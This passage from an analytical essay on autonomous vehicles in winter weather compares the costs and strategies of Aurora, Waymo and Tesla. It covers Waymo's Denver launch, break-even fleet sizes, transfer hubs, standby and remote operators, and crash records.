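Aurora added rain, fog and heavy wind to its operational design domain in February 2026, when it had about ten driverless trucks, far fewer than any break-even fleet in the table. But it plans to have more than 1,000 trucks by the end of 2027, and engineering done now will serve those too. If a project takes two years and the fleet doubles every year, a company that needs 830 trucks at completion should start when it has about 210. The risk is that the fleet grows more slowly than planned, as Aurora's has, and the company still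 has to pay for the engineering.

Hardware complicates the choice because a company may have to install it on vehicles that never need it. If only one truck in ten drives in snow but all ten carry $4,000 of snow equipment, each truck that drives in snow has to earn an extra $40,000 to pay for it. Equipping only the northern trucks avoids that cost, but then the company has to build and maintain two kinds of truck and can't freely move them between regions.

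### Waymo's path to Denver

Waymo has tested in cold weather since 2012, according to Waymo (2017), but it took another 14 years to open a service in a city with heavy snow. It began commercial service in places such as Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Robert Chen, the company's product lead for weather, said that Waymo wanted a service people could use "not just eight or nine or ten months out of the year" (Hawkins, 2025, *Is Waymo ready for winter?*).

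Chen said that snowy conditions often made up less than 5% of Waymo's data, and rarer kinds a fraction of a percent. By October 2025 the company had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, according to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). Those miles are useful for training but far too few to prove safety in snow on their own. Waymo supplemented them with simulation and closed-course tests, in which it could make a car lose traction on ice without endangering anyone.

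Chen says the fifth-generation system can handle cold weather and light snow. Waymo designed the sixth for severe winters, with tiny wipers to clear snow from the roof lidar and stronger heaters to defrost the sensors. Westword's *Will Denver’s Snowless Winter Affect Waymo’s Rollout?* reports that Waymo also wrote new radar algorithms to track objects better in rain and snow, and redesigned the lidar to see through more weather. The software is meant to distinguish snow, slush, ice and ordinary road, and to adjust the car's speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip.

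Waymo's account of this work does not specify which tyres the cars use, though tyres affect how much grip the cars have. InsideEVs points out that the new cars are electric, so they can redistribute power within a fraction of a second when a wheel slips. This helps a car pull away and hold its line on a slippery road, but it cannot add the friction needed to stop in a short distance.

Black ice remains difficult. Frances Zhu, who researches autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, told Westword that it is "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". Chen said the cars can handle it, citing freezing weather in Austin. He said a car that hits a slippery patch reports the location to the rest of the fleet.

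Waymo's cars arrived in Denver in September 2025, and the company planned to open to the public early in 2026. The city then had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century, leaving less opportunity to test in snow there. Waymo said its cars had already driven in lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast, and that what one car learns benefits all of them. That experience should help the cars recognise slush, but it is less useful for learning which Denver streets the city ploughs late. Waymo was also still working out where to pick people up among snowbanks and how to schedule charging in freezing temperatures.

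By August 2026, dozens of Waymo's new Ojai vans had carried employees around Denver for more than a month, and many drove empty (Chuang, 2026, *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*). Public rides began on 1 September, with dozens of vans covering 60 square miles, most of the city but not the airport (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). Waymo let riders in gradually from a list of tens of thousands.

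Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, while Nashville, Waymo's coldest city before Denver, gets less than five. Waymo did not say at the Denver launch whether its vans would drive in snow, according to The Next Web. In summer 2025, a Waymo product director told Smart Cities Dive that the company had "not yet validated" its system for driverless operation in snow. Waymo has since announced that it will set guidelines for when cars may operate in each city, but it has not published a snow depth or a minimum level of grip for Denver. It told the Star Tribune that it hopes to serve Minnesota all year, but that no driver should be on the road in some conditions. Launching in September gave Waymo some weeks of easy driving in Denver before the winter of 2026–27, its first there with paying passengers.

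A rough calculation suggests why Denver came late. In February 2026 Waymo's 3,000 vehicles provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 19 per vehicle per day. If each ride earns $10 after variable costs and snow would otherwise stop service for 30 days a year, handling snow is worth $5,700 a year per car. Waymo would need about 3,500 cars in snowy cities to cover $20 million in a year, and 60 cars in Denver would bring in only $342,000. The project makes sense as preparation for Detroit, Minneapolis and other cold cities, and perhaps for Munich, but not for Denver alone.

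Waymo also uses the winter-ready vehicles where winters are mild. It had about 300 Ojais in commercial service when it opened them to all riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). The heaters are of little use in Phoenix, but a single design is simpler to build, and the sixth generation's other improvements are useful everywhere.

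Waymo's move from warm cities to winter tests and then to Denver fits the break-even reasoning but is only moderate evidence for it. State law also affects where Waymo can operate. New York, for example, still requires a driver, so snow was not the only obstacle there. Waymo also started cold-weather tests before it had a commercial fleet, which only a company with patient investors can afford.

### Hubs, standby drivers, remote staff and seasonal service

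An operator can also leave the hard conditions to people or avoid them. The table compares several ways to do this. Its figures are invented, except for the two staffing ratios. Trucks earn $0.30 a mile and taxis $190 a day, as in the examples above.

| Substitute | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|
| Two busy transfer hubs | $100 per truck trip |
| Human driver on 30 bad days, with other work on the rest | $3,300 net loss per truck a year |
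| Human driver on full-time standby | $60,000 per truck a year |
| One remote assistant for 43 vehicles | $6,100 per vehicle a year |
| One remote operator for three vehicles | $87,600 per vehicle a year |
| No taxi service on 30 snowy days | $5,700 lost per car a year |
| No taxi service for five winter months | $28,500 lost per car a year |

**Transfer hubs** let driverless trucks avoid city streets. If a hub costs $1.5 million a year to run and handles 100 transfers a day, each transfer costs $41, and half an hour of waiting adds $9. A trip needs two transfers, which cost $100 in total. If driverless haulage saves $0.30 a mile, the highway leg must be at least 330 miles long to recover that cost. With only 20 transfers a day, the two transfers cost $429 and the minimum distance exceeds 1,400 miles. Hubs therefore suit a few busy routes, and their cost per transfer falls as the fleet grows.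 Mohan judges that driverless trucks might be profitable on trips of about 100 miles, but at this saving the hubs would have to cost no more than $30 per trip.

The saving may be smaller for a haulier that rents the automated driver. Labour makes up about 40% of trucking costs, or $0.90 of the average $2.26 a mile. Aurora's target fee is at least $0.85 a mile, which leaves at most $0.05 a mile, or $20 on a 400-mile trip, to pay for the hubs. The haulier's gain would have to come mainly from running trucks while a human driver would be resting.

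Remote driving could replace some hubs. Hans and Walter describe a truck that drives itself on the highway and a remote driver who takes over on the surface streets at each end. At $30 an hour, twenty minutes of remote driving costs $10 in wages, much less than a transfer. But the truck needs remote-driving equipment and reliable mobile coverage on every street it uses.

A small fleet can keep its customers by using human drivers on bad days, and this is cheap if the drivers have other work. Over 30 bad days a year, a truck that averages 548 miles a day covers 16,400 miles. A driver costs $0.50 a mile, so the operator loses $0.20 on each mile, or $3,300 in total. The loss for 100 trucks is $330,000 a year, compared with $20 million for the engineering.

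This works only if drivers are available on stormy days, and a driver who has no other work needs a full wage. At $30 an hour for 2,000 hours, one driver on permanent standby costs $60,000 a year, more than twice what the truck gains from 80,000 extra miles. The truck also needs a usable cab for the driver, so the operator can't save money by removing the seat and steering wheel.

Remote assistance is less expensive per vehicle because each assistant serves many vehicles. Waymo has 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which comes to 613,200 hours a year. At $30 an hour, that would cost $18.4 million, or $6,100 per vehicle. Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week at the time, so the cost was at most about $0.09 a mile. The actual figure is probably lower because half of Waymo's remote workforce is abroad, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

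Human Progress argues that this ratio shows how rarely the cars need help. Even if every agent were always busy, helping one car at a time, the average car would get help at most about 2.3% of the time, or 1.4 minutes an hour. But a car could still depend on that help at critical moments. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. At American wages, staffing at that ratio would cost $87,600 a year per vehicle, a third of the cost of a driver in each vehicle around the clock.

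Seasonal service makes sense if the hard conditions come in one long spell. Denver's snow is scattered, so a taxi company that closed for five months to avoid 30 snowy days would also lose about 120 good days, along with customers who need a ride in January. Pausing only on snowy days would lose a fifth as many days, provided the forecast is reliable. Trucks are easier to use seasonally because an operator can move them to southern routes for the winter, but only if those routes have enough freight for all of them.

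These substitutes tend to lose their advantage as a fleet grows, because the cost of standby drivers and lost days rises with every vehicle, while a company pays for most of the engineering needed to drive in snow only once. Hubs are the exception, since their cost per trip falls as traffic increases.

### Starting narrow or starting wide

Waymo and Aurora removed the driver in a few places and then widened their domains. Tesla has mostly done the opposite. It sells a Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), that customers can use on most kinds of road, and it intends to remove the need for supervision later.

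Starting wide gives Tesla data from far more conditions. By January 2026 its customers had driven 7.4 billion miles with the system, according to The Verge. If 1% of those miles were in snow, Tesla would have 74 million snowy miles, while Waymo reported tens of thousands. Tesla also doesn't pay the drivers. Test drivers earning $30 an hour and averaging 25 mph would have cost $1.20 a mile, or almost $9 billion in total. Chief executive Elon Musk argues that the large customer fleet gives the company the advantage because those cars will soon drive themselves. If he is right, Tesla could add driverless cars in thousands of towns by updating software, without first sending out a fleet of its own.

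Supervised miles do not show how the car would have performed alone. Suppose a system would crash once every 100,000 miles without a driver, and drivers prevent 95% of those crashes. With drivers, it crashes once every two million miles, so removing them would raise the crash rate twentyfold. Tesla can study each intervention and simulate what would have happened without it, but that evidence depends on the simulation. The Verge therefore calls Tesla's supervised miles and Waymo's driverless miles "not comparable stats".

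Supervision makes early mistakes less dangerous. When a supervised car heads for a row of cones, its driver can brake, and the company gets a recording of the failure. Waymo's driverless cars had nobody at the wheel to brake when they drove into closed freeway lanes. However, a supervising driver has to be watching, and may not be after months without needing to intervene.

The companies also disagree about sensors. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar, lidar and detailed maps. Eran Ofir of Imagry, which sells mapless driving software, told Smart Cities Dive that map-dependent cars may struggle in winter storms and that Tesla's software takes cues from everything around it. Safety researcher Phil Koopman told Hawkins that blowing snow gives cameras a lot of trouble and that radar will help. Ofir has a point about maps, since snow can bury the kerbs and lane markings they show.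 But a car without a map can't see those markings either, and Waymo's cars also respond to what their sensors detect.

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a human supervisor in each car. The table lists its steps since then. The January entry comes from Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). The March entry comes from Electrek (2026), and its count is based largely on sightings of cars on the street. The June count comes from Leodex's *Tesla expands unsupervised robotaxi fleet across Austin metro* (2026). The launch dates in other cities come from *Tesla Robotaxi Tracker* (2026), published by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories.

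| Date in 2026 | Service without a human supervisor on board |
|---|---|
| January | "A few" cars in Austin |
| March | 4 to 8 cars in Austin |
| April | Dallas and Houston added |
| June | 13 to 20 cars in Austin |
| July | Miami added |

By March, Tesla's Austin service area had grown from 20 to about 245 square miles. Tesla had at most eight unsupervised cars there, or about one for every 30 square miles. Waymo opened in Denver with dozens of cars in 60 square miles. Tesla's large service area may show that its software can handle many streets, but the small fleet suggests the company was not yet confident enough to use it there often. Tesla staff also supervised the Austin cars remotely, according to Electrek. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still used safety drivers in July.

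That month, Tesla's head of artificial intelligence told investors that its unsupervised cars had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" includes every injury crash, the record is too short to show much. In February, Waymo's fleet drove that far in about 16 hours. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so they would have about a 24% chance of covering the same distance without one.

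Tesla then introduced the Cybercab, which it designed for driverless service, in Austin around September. Cybercabs crashed eight times in their first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). The breakdown in Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* is less alarming. Four of the crashes happened in driverless taxi service at no more than about 5 mph, and both crashes with reported injuries happened during faster tests with a driver on board. We can't calculate a crash rate without knowing how many miles the Cybercabs drove, and other drivers may have been at fault in the low-speed crashes.

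Critics think the record is getting worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a pseudonymous analyst's newsletter, found that crashes had risen faster than miles for both the supervised system and the robotaxis. In the first nine months of 2026, the supervised system's crashes with airbag deployment rose 186% on city streets and 160% on highways compared with a year earlier. City streets' share of miles also rose, from 36% to 42%, but highway crashes rose almost as fast as city crashes, so harder roads can't explain most of the increase. Some of it must reflect the growing number of customers using the system.

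Motorhead also counted five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports and questioned whether the robotaxis are Level 4. That depends on whether the operators only advised the cars or had to drive them out of danger.

Waymo has much stronger evidence for driverless taxis. By June 2026 it had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, about 700 times Tesla's July figure, with a far lower injury-crash rate than human drivers. Waymo was providing 500,000 paid rides a week in April, according to Electrek (2026), and Denver became its 14th city. Its failures with freeways and flooding show that starting with a narrow domain doesn't prevent serious mistakes when the domain grows. Aurora has shown less, since it has few trucks and had an observer in each cab until July.

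Tesla's approach may still succeed. Its data from supervised driving could make later expansion much faster, and a car with only cameras may be cheaper to build. But a trucking company has less reason to start with a wide range of conditions, because it has to pay its drivers, whereas Tesla's customers pay for the system and supervise it unpaid.

Tesla has also started with a narrow operating domain wherever it has removed the supervisor. The four cities where it ran unsupervised cars in July are all in Texas or Florida, which have permissive laws and hardly any snow.
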